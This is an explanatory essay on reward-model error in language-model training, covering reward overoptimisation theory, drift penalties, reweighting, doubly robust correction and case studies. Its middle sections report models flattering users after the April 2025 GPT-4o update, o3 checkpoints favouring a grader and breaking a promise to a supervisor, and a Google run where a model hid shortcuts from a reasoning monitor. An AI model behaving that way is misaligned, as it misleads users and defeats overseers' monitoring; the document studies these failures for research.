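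If the reward model wrongly scores the mediocre response −1, the average reward falls to −0.98 and only the best response scores above it. The error helps because training no longer shifts probability toward the mediocre response, so the best response's probability grows by about 2% per unit of time from the start.

Shang and colleagues prove that the delay caused by a mediocre response, measured as the difference between the two training times, can be arbitrarily long if the best response is rare enough to begin with. The ratio between those times that their bounds guarantee grows much more slowly, in proportion to the best response's initial probability raised to the power −1/13. The result also changes when the responses share features. Learning one response can help with the other if their features are similar, but the policy may never reach the best response if their features conflict.

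The same arithmetic explains why a mediocre score for a bad response does damage. If the response that scores 0.8 is really worth −1, the policy still moves towards it first and can stay there for a long time before moving to the best response, which has a higher score. The table gives the full classification.

| Error | Effect |
|---|---|
| A bad response scores above the best one | Harmful: the policy can settle on it |
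| A bad response that is more common than the best one scores above the policy's average | Harmful: training can stall on it |
| A response gets a wrong score that is below the policy's initial average | Usually benign, unless it is the best response |
| A response that the initial policy almost never gives gets a wrong score | Benign for a limited amount of training |
| A mediocre response that is more common than the best one gets a low score | Beneficial: it prevents a stall |

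The fourth row seems to contradict Fluri and colleagues, whose examples all depend on rare responses. The two analyses differ in how far training goes. Fluri and colleagues assume that training finds the policy with the highest learned reward, however rare its responses were at first. Shang and colleagues assume that training runs for a fixed time and rewards stay between −1 and 1, so a rare response has little influence because its effect on training scales with its probability. But the probability below which a response has little influence shrinks exponentially with training time, by a factor of about 22,000 per unit of time if the responses' feature vectors have length 1. Errors on rare responses may therefore be harmless in a short run but determine the policy after a long one.

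The classification suggests a better accuracy measure, called harm-aware accuracy, which doesn't penalise a reward model for ranking a pair wrongly if the worse response still scores below the current policy's average, since training will push that response down anyway. To test it, Shang and colleagues trained four small language models with each of 13 reward models, three times each, and used another reward model as the gold reward. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the gain in gold reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but its rank correlation with the gain stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings. Giving more weight to pairs that the policy was likely to produce didn't consistently help.

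These correlations are well below the 0.61 that Wen and colleagues found for PPO. The two experiments differ in many ways, but the 13 reward models were more varied than ten copies trained on different amounts of noise, so comparing them is closer to the choice a developer faces. Accuracy on a public benchmark, RewardBench 2, was much less predictive than accuracy on examples from the policy's own training prompts.

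The theory did better at predicting when partial credit backfires. Shang and colleagues trained a model to follow two instructions at once, such as starting the response with a verb. One reward gave half a point for each instruction followed, and the other gave a point only for following both. When the model followed one instruction much more often than the other before training, partial credit could lead it to learn only the easier one, while the all-or-nothing reward could teach both. This didn't always happen, and sometimes partial credit worked where the all-or-nothing reward failed. If the model almost never follows both instructions, an all-or-nothing reward gives it almost nothing to learn from.

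### Tying the penalty to the correlation

If a reward model can't be trusted far from its data, a developer can keep the policy close to that data. Laidlaw and colleagues work out how close it needs to stay, given the correlation ρ between learned and true reward under the reference policy. Rescale both rewards so that under the reference policy they have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The learned reward is then

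r = ρh + √(1 − ρ²) u

where u also has a standard deviation of 1 and has no correlation with h. Training can raise the average of u as well as that of h, but only by moving away from the reference policy. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of u can rise by at most √χ², where

χ² = E_p[p(y)/p₀(y)] − 1

is the chi-squared divergence between the trained policy p and the reference policy p₀. Solving for h gives the guarantee:

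gain in h ≥ (1/ρ) [gain in r − √((1 − ρ²) χ²)]

In the three-response example from the start, where a rare bad response had a learned reward of 3 and a true reward of −1, ρ is 0.97. The table compares the guaranteed and actual gains for this example, in standard deviations under the reference policy.

| β | Gain in learned reward | χ² | Guaranteed gain in true reward | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
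| 1 | 0.50 | 0.3 | 0.37 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 1.12 | 8.0 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 2.65 | 189 | −0.79 | −0.79 |

A developer who stopped while the guaranteed gain was still rising would have avoided the collapse. But the formula requires the correlation over everything the reference policy might write, and a sample of 300 responses would probably give a correlation of 1. The penalty term would then be zero, and the guaranteed gain would equal the whole apparent gain.

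Laidlaw and colleagues propose replacing the usual KL penalty during training with a multiple of the square root of the chi-squared divergence, subtracted from the learned reward. Chi-squared divergence grows much faster than KL divergence when a policy favours responses that were extremely rare under the reference policy. In the heavy-tailed example given earlier, a policy devotes 1% of its output to responses that the reference policy gives once in a billion times. Its KL divergence is only 0.15, but its chi-squared divergence is about 100,000.

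They tested this in the five environments where they had seen correlations break down. For the language model, a larger reward model supplied the true reward. The reference policy scored 16.37, and training without a penalty lowered this to 9.16. The best KL penalty raised it to 16.81 and the best chi-squared penalty to 16.94. The difference between the two penalties is small compared with the variation between runs. The researchers also picked the best penalty strength using the true reward, which a developer couldn't do.

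The gains were larger in tasks with many steps. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, the proxy reward put too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy could stay close to the reference policy's actions by giving only slightly less insulin at each step, yet let the patient's blood sugar drift far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore penalised a policy for differing from the reference policy in the situations it reaches as well as in its actions. True reward was −72,600 for the reference policy, −73,400 with the usual KL penalty on actions and −47,600 with their method. The two penalties are the same for a chatbot that gives a single answer, but they differ for agents that take many steps.

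### Refitting the reward model as the policy moves

A developer can also update the reward model to suit the policy's new responses. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) presents a way to do this without collecting new labels. No reward model can match human judgement exactly, so fitting one favours accuracy on responses that are common in the data over accuracy on rare ones. Training changes which responses the policy produces, so the reward model is no longer fitted to the right ones, and even unlimited data from the reference policy wouldn't correct this.

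Their method refits the reward model to the old comparisons, but gives each pair of responses A and B the weight

w = [p(A) p(B)] / [p₀(A) p₀(B)]

If the current policy is three times as likely as the reference policy to write A and twice as likely to write B, the pair counts six times. With enough data, the refitted reward model does as well on the current policy's responses as any reward model of its type could. The amount of data needed depends on the largest weight, because a few heavily weighted pairs can dominate the fit. In practice, Ackermann and colleagues refit only once or twice, after the policy has trained for a while, and each time they start measuring drift from the current policy instead of the original one.

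A 1-billion-parameter policy trained with ordinary PPO summarized Reddit posts better than the reference summaries 62.9% of the time, as judged by a gold reward model. One refit raised this to 71.4% and two refits to 73.6%. When GPT-4.1 nano provided the labels and verdicts instead, two refits raised the win rate from 57.0% to 70.4%. Gains on a chatbot task were only about three or four percentage points.

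Much of the improvement seems to come from changing the drift penalty. In a separate run, PPO won 59.6% of comparisons. Moving the penalty's reference point while keeping the original reward model raised this to 67.5%, and the full method reached 68.6% after one refit and 71.7% after two. Weakening the KL penalty in ordinary PPO also helped, but less than the full method. To keep the weights stable, Ackermann and colleagues flattened them heavily by raising them to the power 0.001, which turns a weight of a million into 1.014. The results are therefore weaker evidence about full reweighting than the theory might suggest.

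Reweighting also can't add information that the labels lack. In the bomb example, if none of the labelled pairs includes the harmful style that the reward model overrates, no reweighting will expose the mistake. Finding it would take a new human judgement of a response in that style.

### When the policy learns what its grader rewards

In the cases so far, the policy found the reward model's errors by trial and error. A capable language model might also work out what its grader is likely to reward and aim for that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested whether reinforcement learning encourages this. It used four successive versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 from one training run, which focused on capabilities and included no safety training.

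A model that serves its users and a model that serves its grader behave alike as long as both want the same thing. The researchers separated them by changing what the model had learned about each party's wishes. They trained one copy on thousands of invented articles, memos and style guides according to which the grader rewards one way of writing code and users prefer the opposite. A second copy learned the reverse. For a coding style f, the measure is

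grader gap = rate of f when the grader wants f and users don't − rate of f when users want f and the grader doesn't

A positive gap means the model follows the grader's preferences over the other party's. The design uses two parties with conflicting preferences because an earlier version, with documents about only one party, gave misleading results. Models tended to infer that the other parties wanted the same things.

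The styles were matters of taste, such as single or double quotation marks. The researchers set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. The grader gap, averaged over 14 coding tests, rose from the earliest version to the latest in all three comparisons. Gaps in pairs without the grader changed comparatively little, which makes it less likely that later versions had simply become better at absorbing documents. The rise was strong on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two.

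Another experiment was about honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain file-editing tool, and then faced a task it could finish only with that tool. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task and leadership wants honesty | Documents say the reverse |
|---|---|---|
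| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version was more honest than the early one when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty, and much less honest otherwise. A test involving falsifying reports showed a similar pattern.

To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of an open model, one each to please the user, the grader and OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks the method identified the right party each time, but on the three other tests the user-pleasing model slightly favoured the grader. They also tested an open model that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tasks. The cheating model's average grader gap for one coding style was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

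The experiment recorded how the model responded to claims about a fictional code grader described in the documents, so it did not directly measure how often a real reward model is wrong. But *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account by the same researchers, points out that with an imperfect grader, such a policy can pursue what looks correct over what is correct.

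That would make reward error differential between policies. An early policy's mistakes are mostly unrelated to what the grader overlooks, but a later policy might make its mistakes where it predicts the grader will miss them. An error rate measured on the early policy's responses would then be too low for the later one. Such a policy would also weaken the argument that errors on rare responses are benign. That argument assumes the policy almost never produces those responses, but a policy that can predict what the grader will overrate doesn't have to find them by chance.

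## The ChatGPT update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because it flattered people. The company had trained it partly on users' ratings, and then relied on what users liked when deciding to release it.

### What OpenAI changed and why it went ahead

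OpenAI's fullest account of the update is *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May 2025. OpenAI trains its chat models on several reward signals at once, which cover such things as whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. It also included fresher data and changes to memory, which lets the chatbot draw on earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

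In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed that the combined changes had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It said that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and that memory makes sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence that memory does so broadly. It published no weights and no results from training without the new signal, so outsiders can't tell how much each change contributed. A later newspaper investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), puts more of the blame on feedback. It reports that OpenAI's teams found they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

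Before the release, the model did well on OpenAI's offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of test prompts. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, and the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that these users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily. But some of the expert testers who talk to each model before launch said this one felt slightly off. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published rules for its models, the Model Spec, discouraged it.

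Accounts differ on how clear the testers' warning was. OpenAI says that its hands-on testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more worried about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had opened a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update because of positive signals from users, and later described the decision as the wrong call.

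The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the system prompt to soften this behaviour, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic. If he was right, the restored version, from late March, was already sycophantic, though less so, and an A/B test against it would have measured only the latest increase.

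OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to block launches over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would give hands-on testing more weight and, in some cases, let volunteers try a model before release.

### How one term can tip a weighted reward

Suppose that training maximises a weighted average of a main reward and a reward based on user feedback:

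R = (1 − w) r_main + w r_user

In an invented example, a user asks about a weak business plan, and the policy is equally likely to give a candid answer or a flattering one. Flattery scores 1 below candour on the main reward and 3 above it on user feedback. Its lead in the combined reward is therefore

−(1 − w) + 3w = 4w − 1

which is positive once feedback has more than a quarter of the weight. The formula for the optimal policy turns this lead into a share of answers:

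| Weight on user feedback | Flattery's lead | Flattering answers at β = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −1.0 | 2% |
| 10% | −0.6 | 8% |
| 20% | −0.2 | 31% |
| 25% | 0 | 50% |
| 30% | 0.2 | 69% |
| 40% | 0.6 | 92% |

The main reward ranks the two answers correctly in every row, but the feedback term outweighs it when the feedback weight is above 25%. That threshold depends on the scale of the scores. If the feedback scores were spread twice as widely, so that the flattering answer led by 6, the threshold would fall to one seventh. Even if OpenAI had published its weights, the weights alone wouldn't have shown how much influence the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had.

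By the same arithmetic, changes that each pass on their own can fail when combined. Suppose one change introduces feedback at a weight of 15%, and two others each raise flattery's combined score by 0.3. With only the first change, 17% of answers are flattering, and with only one of the others, 6% are. With all three, flattery leads by 0.2 and 69% of answers are flattering.

A signal can also look useful because it detects failures that another signal is already removing. OpenAI points out that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. In a hypothetical example, 40% of answers are broken, 50% are candid and 10% are flattering, with true rewards of −5, 0 and −1. User feedback scores them −5, 0 and 3. Over all the answers, feedback has a correlation of 0.91 with the true reward, because both give broken answers very low scores. Once the main reward has trained the policy not to give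 broken answers, only candid and flattering ones remain, and feedback scores the flattering ones higher even though their true reward is lower.

A developer can look for this before training. In the identity that Shapira and colleagues use, the covariance between flattery and the learned reward sets the direction in which training moves the policy. For a combined reward, that covariance splits into one part per signal:

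Cov(f, R) = (1 − w) Cov(f, r_main) + w Cov(f, r_user)

where f is 1 for a flattering answer and 0 otherwise. In the business-plan example, the first covariance is −0.25 and the second is 0.75. The negative one is what it means for a primary signal to hold sycophancy in check. The calculation needs only a sample of the current policy's answers, scored by each signal and marked for flattery, but somebody has to think of flattery first.

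Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, infers that OpenAI trained a reward model to predict users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this model was too easy to over-optimise. Lambert adds that reinforcement learning with several rewards will always raise the simplest one. "Always" is too strong, because under the ideal formula only the weighted sum of the rewards matters. Real training may well pick up the easiest gains first, however. The failure also doesn't require poor coverage, which Gao and colleagues suspected of causing over-optimisation. In the example, half the answers are flattering before training starts, and the feedback reward may have predicted users' ratings perfectly.

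### Why the user test was weak evidence

OpenAI's A/B tests track thumbs ratings, users' preferences in side-by-side comparisons, and usage patterns. The first of these is the same kind of data that the new reward came from, and the second is close to it. To see what follows, write q for the quality of an answer and f for how much its flattery appeals to the user:

training signal = q + f + e₁

user test = q + f + e₂

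Suppose all four quantities are independent, q and f have variance 1, and the errors e₁ and e₂ have variance 0.2. The training signal and the user test then correlate at 0.91 with each other, but each correlates at only 0.67 with quality. A developer who saw the 0.91 might think the test had validated the signal, even though flattery accounts for half of their covariance.

When the user test compares two policies, it estimates the change in q plus the change in f. If approval rises by 0.5, quality may have risen by 0.5, or it may have fallen by 0.3 while the appeal of flattery rose by 0.8. The error is differential, because the new policy flatters more than the old one. If quality did fall, the update is an instance of the surrogate paradox. The expert testers' judgements were few and subjective, but they didn't come from users the model had just flattered, so they could add information that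 even many more user ratings couldn't.

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict a similar signal, whether a user of Meta's chatbot would react to a message with a heart. Users do this for about one message in 1,000. For each of ten versions of the chatbot, they compared the reward model's average score on 10,000 fixed prompts with the change in the rate of hearts in live tests. The correlation was 0.95, equivalent to a trial-level R² of 0.90.

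That is good evidence that the reward model predicts hearts, but it doesn't show that hearts reflect lasting satisfaction. For that, Han and colleagues relied on an association among users. People whose share of hearts was ten percentage points higher on their first day had 8% higher odds of still using the chatbot in the second week. The link between complete response and survival among breast cancer patients was similar evidence, and it gave almost no indication of which treatments worked better. Meta also hadn't directly trained any of the ten versions to earn hearts.

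Han and colleagues then trained three models, with weights of 0.7 on helpfulness, 0.3 on safety, and 0, 0.1 or 0.3 on predicted hearts. Each reward scored its own set of prompts, so the rewards were not summed for each answer and affected one another through the network they all trained. In a live test, the weight of 0.1 raised the rate of hearts by 9.7% and the weight of 0.3 by 28%. Helpfulness scores fell more at the higher weight, while safety scores fell by similar amounts in the two models trained on hearts. The models' tone became more "bubbly", and heavy optimisation could produce repeated sign-offs such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

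Choosing a model by hearts alone in a live test would have selected the one with the largest loss of helpfulness. Han and colleagues recommend using the heart score to block bad releases, but only alongside separate checks on helpfulness, factuality and safety, because it mainly captures positive tone. The heart model also tended to give justified refusals lower scores, since users seldom reward a chatbot for refusing a request. Filtering the training data barely helped, so Meta relied on the separate safety reward to counteract this.

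### Whether OpenAI chose the wrong target

On one reading of the April update, OpenAI's mistake was in its goal rather than its measurement. It wanted answers that users would approve of in the moment, measured that approval correctly and got what it asked for. The company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, leans towards this reading when it says that the update "focused too much on short-term feedback". Lambert quotes Jeff Bezos's remark that when data and anecdotes disagree, the data are usually sound but measure the wrong thing.

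The two readings call for different fixes. More ratings and a larger reward model would help if the thumbs reward predicted approval poorly, but would only make the policy better at flattery if it predicted approval well. Users' reactions later that year give the second reading some support. In August OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the less validating GPT-5 as the default model, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that some users found it colder and felt they had lost a friend.

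On the other hand, users themselves complained about the April update right away. A person may like one answer full of praise but be tired of it by the tenth. If so, approval of single answers was a poor measure even of what users like. But the complaints came from ChatGPT's most vocal users, and those in the A/B test had liked the model, so it's hard to know what most people would have said after a month.

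The choice of target seems to better explain what went wrong in training, since the user test confirmed that people liked what the policy had learned to produce. That doesn't excuse the release process. OpenAI had already written that it didn't want sycophancy, so it wanted more than approval, but none of its formal tests measured sycophancy.

Lambert writes that some respected people in the field suspect OpenAI made the model flattering on purpose and reversed course only because of the reaction. Lambert disagrees and blames an error in training and evaluation. Hill and Valentino-DeVries do report that the share of users who returned daily or weekly had become an important measure at OpenAI by then. That could explain why OpenAI gave so much weight to good user numbers, even if no one intended to make the model flattering.

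Part of the disagreement is about whose judgement should count. Lambert quotes the researcher John Schulman, who thinks sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and labels the answers. A thumbs rating always comes from the person who asked, and someone who asks about their own business plan has a stake in hearing that it is good. Having an outsider rate the same answers would help to separate the two readings. If only the person who asked prefers flattery, the ratings record that preference accurately, but it is the wrong judgement to train on.

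Longer-term measures don't automatically solve this problem. *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (OpenAI, August 2025) announced that the company had changed how it used feedback and was improving how it measured long-term usefulness. It also said that OpenAI pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, but according to the employees, the April update had done well on daily returns too.

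### How laboratories have since checked their signals

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes scoring answers to realistic conversations for sycophancy and using that score as a separate reward signal in training. On a fixed set of test conversations, GPT-5's main chat model had a sycophancy score of 0.052, against 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o. In early A/B tests on real traffic, sycophancy was 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying ones. Measuring sycophancy directly is clearly better than asking whether users liked the answers. However, if the scorer used in training also produced these results, any kind of flattery it misses would be neither penalised in training nor counted in the results.

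In a later case, the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces this to a reward for a playful "Nerdy" personality that users could select. That personality wrote 2.5% of all answers but accounted for 66.7% of the uses of "goblin", which works out at about 78 times as many per answer as everywhere else. To find the cause, OpenAI compared the scores of outputs for the same task with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". The Nerdy reward scored outputs with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets. This comparison is close to calculating a covariance for each signal, and it worked because users and employees had already noticed which words to look for.

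OpenAI had applied the reward only when the Nerdy personality was switched on, yet creature words increased by nearly the same proportion when it was off. Restricting the faulty signal to a small share of prompts didn't confine its error to those prompts. OpenAI removed the signal and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it also overused creature words.

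In Google's case, from October 2026, the company meant to penalize a model for taking shortcuts, such as gaming a test instead of solving the task, but accidentally applied the penalty to the model's written reasoning too. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). In a small training run that wasn't part of any production model, terms related to such shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions associated with shortcuts rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If shortcuts as a whole also rose by 26%, unmentioned ones became about four times as common. A monitor that searched the reasoning for those terms would have reported an improvement, because it would have had the same flaw as the penalty, much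 as OpenAI's user test had the same flaw as the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In a comparable run where the penalty didn't cover the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before.

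## Correcting the training objective for reward model error

OpenAI discovered the flaws in its reward signals only after they had affected its models. A developer who has human judgements of some responses can correct for such flaws during training, by measuring how far the reward model departs from those judgements and including the difference in the training objective. *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) does this with a technique that statisticians first developed to handle missing data and estimate treatment effects.

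The error they want to remove is plug-in bias. Training should maximise E_p[h], the average true reward of the policy's responses. Nobody can observe that average, so developers plug in the learned reward and maximise E_p[r] instead. The difference is

E_p[r] − E_p[h] = E_p[r − h]

The objective is therefore off by exactly the reward model's average error on the policy's own responses. More prompts and sampled responses make the estimate of the objective more precise but leave this error unchanged. Liu and colleagues list the growth of this error during optimisation among the most important open problems in the statistics of RLHF.

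Suppose a prompt has two possible responses. People approve of A 60% of the time and of B 40% of the time. The reference policy gives A 80% of the time and B 20%, and a new policy reverses these shares. The reward model scores A correctly at 0.6 but scores B too high, at 0.7. Switching to the new policy lowers actual approval from 0.56 to 0.44, but the average reward model score rises from 0.62 to 0.68.

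### Three estimates of one policy

The plug-in figure of 0.68 is the direct estimate. It needs a reward model but no further human labels.

The reweighted estimate uses labels and no reward model. People have judged responses that the reference policy wrote, and each judgement counts in proportion to how much more often the new policy would write that response:

E_p[h] = E_p₀[w h], where w(y) = p(y) / p₀(y)

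The weight is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 for A and 0.8/0.2 = 4 for B. The estimate is 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 4 × 0.4 = 0.44, which is correct. But the calculation requires the reference policy's probabilities, which developers don't always know, because the labelled responses may come from another company's model or from a mixture of models.

The doubly robust estimate starts from the direct one and adds the reweighted residuals, the gaps between human judgements and the reward model's scores:

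E_p[r] + E_p₀[w (h − r)]

In the example, the residual is 0 for A and −0.3 for B. The correction is 0.2 × 4 × (−0.3) = −0.24, which lowers 0.68 to 0.44. The table shows what happens when the developer also gets the reference policy wrong.

| Mistake | Direct | Reweighted | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Reward model gives B 0.7 | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Developer takes the reference policy to be 50–50 | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.44 |
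| Both | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.58 |

If ŵ is the weight that the developer uses and w is the right one, the doubly robust estimate is off by

E_p₀[(ŵ − w)(h − r)]

This is zero if either the weights or the reward model is correct. In the last row, it is 0.2 × (1.6 − 4) × (−0.3), or about 0.14.

When both are wrong, the correction can also make the estimate worse. If the developer believes the reference policy gives B only 5% of the time, B's weight becomes 16 and the estimate drops to −0.28, an impossible approval rate. The weights should average 1 over the logged responses, which provides a partial check. Under the 50–50 assumption, they average 0.64.

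Xu and colleagues apply the idea to comparisons. Their target is the probability that people prefer a response from the new policy to one from the reference policy. Each record contains two reference responses, Y₁ and Y₂, and a label Z, which is 1 if the rater chose Y₁ and 0 otherwise. Let ĝ(a, b) be a preference model's probability that people prefer a to b, and let y be a fresh response from the new policy. The estimates are then averages of these quantities:

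Direct: ½[ĝ(y, Y₁) + ĝ(y, Y₂)]

Reweighted: ½[w(Y₁) Z + w(Y₂)(1 − Z)]

Doubly robust: ½[ĝ(y, Y₁) + ĝ(y, Y₂)] + ½[w(Y₁) − w(Y₂)][Z − ĝ(Y₁, Y₂)]

The added term raises the estimate when people like a response more than the model predicted and the new policy favours that response. Doubly robust preference optimisation (DRPO) trains the policy to maximise this estimate minus a KL penalty. Using probabilities instead of rewards also prevents an absurdly high score from dominating the average, because ĝ can't exceed 1.

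### What the theory guarantees

With enough labels, the doubly robust estimate is correct if either the preference model or the reference policy is correct. Xu and colleagues also consider the more realistic case where both are slightly wrong but improve with more data. If the product of their errors shrinks faster than 1/√n, where n is the number of labelled comparisons, the estimate approaches the lowest mean squared error possible for any well-behaved estimator. With 10,000 labels, 1/√n is 0.01, so errors somewhat below 0.1 each would be small enough.

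The paper's bounds below limit how far the trained policy's true reward can fall short of the best available policy's. In them, e_r is the reward model's error, e_ref is the error in the reference policy, v measures how complex the class of policies is, and c is a constant. The paper's β is the reciprocal of the optimisation strength used here.

| Method | Bound on the shortfall, up to constant factors |
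|---|---|
| DRPO | 1/β + √(v/n) + v/n + e_ref × e_r |
| PPO | 1/β + √(v/n) + v/n + e_r |
| DPO (direct preference optimisation) | exp(−cβ) + β√(v/n) + e_ref |

The PPO bound includes the reward model's error in full, as plug-in bias would suggest, while the DRPO bound includes that error multiplied by the error in the reference policy, e_ref. DPO's implicit reward depends on the reference policy, so errors in that policy affect the reward directly. If the developer's own model wrote all the labelled responses, e_ref is zero and the last term disappears from both the DRPO and DPO bounds.

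All three bounds assume the Bradley-Terry model, but DRPO has a similar guarantee without it, with the shortfall measured in preference probability. In *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, Kallus (2025) notes that using the wrong formula to turn rewards into choices can bias the rewards and misdirect the policy, and develops methods that leave the formula unspecified. DPO also needs a policy class flexible enough to represent the true reward. In *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) show that DPO can otherwise reverse the order of preferences and lower the policy's reward.

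DRPO's most demanding assumption is coverage, which means that, for some fixed C, no policy under consideration makes any response more than C times as likely as the reference policy does. The DRPO and PPO bounds improve as β rises, even though experiments show that strong optimisation eventually does harm, because this assumption excludes the policies that differ most from the reference policy. The other assumptions are that rewards are bounded, that the policy class contains the best policy and isn't too complex, and that the preference model and reference-policy model come from data separate from the labels used for the correction.

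The table leaves out constant factors, including C, which affects the comparison. In the proofs, the last term is multiplied by C for DRPO but only by √C for PPO, so DRPO's term is smaller only if e_ref is below about 1/√C. For that to hold when some responses become 10,000 times as likely, the developer has to know the reference policy's probabilities to within about 1%. DRPO's sampling term, √(v/n), also grows with C, while PPO's doesn't. These are upper bounds, so they can't prove which method will do better in a given case, but they show that DRPO's advantage depends on the trained policy staying near the data.

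### Large weights and clipping

The correction is right on average over many samples of labelled responses, but the estimate from the one sample a developer has can be far off. In the three-response example from the start, at β = 4, the bad response that the reference policy gives 0.1% of the time has a weight of 854. The learned reward averages 2.71 and the true reward averages −0.71. If people label 300 reference responses, there is a 74% chance that none of them is bad, in which case all the residuals are zero and the corrected estimate stays at 2.71. If exactly one is bad, its residual of −4 is multiplied by 854 and the estimate falls to about −8.7.

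Even with moderate weights, the correction adds noise. In the example with A and B, suppose each label is a yes or no. The corrected estimate has a standard error of about 1/√n, so it needs about 18 labels to beat the direct estimate, which is off by 0.24. If the reward model had scored B at 0.45, the direct estimate would be off by only 0.04, and the correction would need about 490 labels to beat it. A correction may therefore not help when the reward model is already good, and in one benchmark on auditing LLM judges, double robustness brought no gain.

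Long responses make the problem worse, because a response's weight is the product of the ratios for all its tokens (words or pieces of words). *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that this product can grow exponentially with length. If the new policy makes each of 128 tokens 5% more likely, the weight is about 500.

The usual remedy is clipping, which replaces any weight above a limit with the limit. *EPIC* (2026), a paper on training language models, describes this as accepting controlled bias in return for less variance. In training, Xu and colleagues clipped weights to between 0.04 and 2.5. With that upper limit, B's weight in the example would fall from 4 to 2.5, and the corrected estimate would be 0.53 instead of 0.44. The remaining bias of 0.09 is the probability that the clipped weight leaves out (0.8 − 2.5 × 0.2 = 0.3) times the reward model's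 error (also 0.3). *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) proves a bound of the same form for policy gradients. Clipping reduces the standard error by more than a third, but it lowers the total error only with fewer than about 75 labels. Beyond that, the bias outweighs the reduction in variance, and adding labels doesn't remove it.

Clipping also removes one of the two guarantees in "doubly robust". The correction is meant to work if either the preference model or the weights are right, but clipping changes the weights. The correction then works only if the preference model is right, because the residuals then average zero whatever weights multiply them. For a 128-token response, the limit of 2.5 takes effect once the new policy makes the average token 0.7% more likely.

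### Tests of doubly robust training

Xu and colleagues tested the estimate on movie reviews, where a sentiment classifier supplied the true preferences. They trained a policy with DPO and estimated how often its reviews would be preferred to the reference policy's. They used random numbers between 0 and 1 as the wrong preference model, and the language model before fine-tuning as the wrong reference policy. The table gives the root mean squared error for a 7-billion-parameter model.

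| Inputs | 500 labels | 1,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Wrong preference model | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Wrong reference policy | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Both wrong | 0.51 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

One correct input clearly helps, but with the wrong preference model the error levels off at 0.13, when in theory it should approach zero. Clipping is a likely reason, since the weights in these estimates were capped at 100. The error keeps falling with the right preference model and the wrong reference policy, where clipping shouldn't make the estimate worse. A random preference model is also an easier test than a biased one, because it doesn't systematically favour any kind of response.

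They then trained policies on two tasks and had a version of GPT-4o compare the outputs. For summaries of Reddit posts they used a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, whose reference policy was somewhat wrong because it had learned from a filtered part of the data. DRPO clearly beat PPO and DPO. It also beat seven variants of DPO, winning between 57.5% and 98.5% of comparisons. The 98.5% was against identity preference optimisation (IPO), which has the same target as DRPO, so IPO's default settings probably explain that margin more than the correction does.

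The other task was dialogue, with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless conversations. DRPO with a Bradley-Terry reward model won 57% of comparisons against PPO with the same reward model, and did about as well as DPO. With a more general preference model, DRPO did best of all the methods. On a benchmark of unfamiliar instructions, however, Dr. DPO, a DPO variant designed for noisy labels, beat the model from before preference training 90.9% of the time, compared with 84.8% for that version of DRPO and 84.1% for ordinary DPO.

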